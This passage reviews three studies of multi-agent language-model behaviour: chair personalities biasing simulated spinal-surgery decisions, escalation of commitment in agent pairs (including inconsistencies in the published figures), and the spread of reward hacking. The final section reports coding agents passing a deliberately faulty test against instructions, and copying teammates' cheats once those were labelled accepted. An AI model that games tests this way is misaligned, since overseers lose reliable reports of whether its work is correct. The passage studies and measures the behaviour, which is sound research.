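In many systems, one agent chairs the discussion and makes the decision. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department with seven agents that discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. They kept the opening reports on each case identical and changed only the instructions to the chair and its deputy.

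A chair with no assigned personality decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs, compared with 93% for an autocratic chair and 2% for an avoidant one. Surgery remained the plan in at least 88% of decisions under every chair, so the personality instructions mainly affected whether the chair chose to operate immediately or order more tests first.

Decisions also looked more reliable when the chair had one of the two strong personalities, autocratic or avoidant. All three runs of a case agreed in 85% to 90% of cases under these chairs, compared with 50% without an assigned personality. But Bai and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce agreement in 81% to 86% of cases under the same chairs. For example, a chair who ignored the patient and chose immediate surgery in a random 93% of runs would choose it three times in a row 80% of the time.

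Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.31 when the chair had no assigned personality, 0.20 when the chair was autocratic and 0.31 when the chair was avoidant. The personalities reduced noise by pushing most cases toward the same decision, but didn't make the chair any better at telling cases apart.

Bias here means a difference from the decisions of a chair with no personality, which may also have been wrong. The instructions also told the autocratic chair to decide quickly and the avoidant one to prefer not operating, so part of the effect comes from following those instructions. When the instructions described only character traits, the autocratic chair kept 57% of its effect and the avoidant one 76%.

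Bai and colleagues compared the results with research on human leaders. The agents given only traits reproduced the quick decisions, delays and extra tests that psychologists would expect. The theories also predicted ignoring warning signs and passing the decision to the patient's family, but the agents did neither.

### Do pairs of agents escalate more?

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's investment task to OpenAI's o4-mini. When a single agent had chosen a division that then did badly, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million, compared with $14.41 million when the division did well. Agents that had inherited a bad investment gave it slightly more, $5.18 million. Staw found the opposite in students, who gave more to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

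After bad results, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before the decision. Pairs of equals escalated their commitment in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%). When one agent decided and the other only advised, pairs escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%).

These rates can't be compared directly with the single agents' results, which are amounts of money. Barkett and colleagues don't state how much a pair had to give the failing division to count as escalating. If the threshold was more than half of the $20 million, none of the 500 single agents in the matching condition escalated, because none gave more than $8 million, but nearly all of them escalated if any amount counted.

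The published figures for pairs also conflict. Barkett and colleagues list the average share of money for the consumer division as 0.462 in unequal pairs and 0.992 in equal ones, which are the same numbers as the escalation rates. Those averages would combine to 0.728, but the reported overall average is 0.487. They also give about 68 as the number of escalations expected in each condition if hierarchy made no difference. Their counts imply 182, and 68 is the expected number of trials without escalation. This may be a slip in the write-up, but if someone reversed the labels for escalation and non-escalation during the analysis, equal pairs almost never escalated.

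Even if the rates are right, discussion may not have caused the difference, because the pairs had different instructions from the single agents and more turns before deciding. Instructions can matter a great deal in this task. In another of the experiments, a single agent playing an executive whose reputation and finances depended on a failing division gave that division 69% of the money. A fair test would give single agents the same instructions and number of turns as pairs, and report the amount invested for both.

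### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents affect one another's conduct. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report a task they couldn't complete. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents.

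When working alone, 7% of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labeled accepted or rejected. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the rise from 7% to 94% is due to the team instructions rather than the teammate's example. The instructions included a sentence explaining that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The example still had a very large effect of its own. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, one cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

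Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting.

Vaid compares the spread of cheating to research on people, who break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. On this account, agents treat the label "accepted" as permission. When the record included a note that an audit had later overturned the approval, 68% of agents copied the cheat, down from 96%. But an example of cheating also shows an agent how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Without the labels, 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 when the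 labels were present.

Agents may repeat an accepted cheat even without a teammate. When the cheat appeared in the record as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. Most of the effect in that experiment therefore came from seeing an approved solution, whoever had written it.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors and no code was labeled accepted. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one cheater doesn't make cheating spread in every task.

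Warnings helped most when they came before approval. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted. Having another agent review the code only partly solved the problem. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop other agents from copying them.
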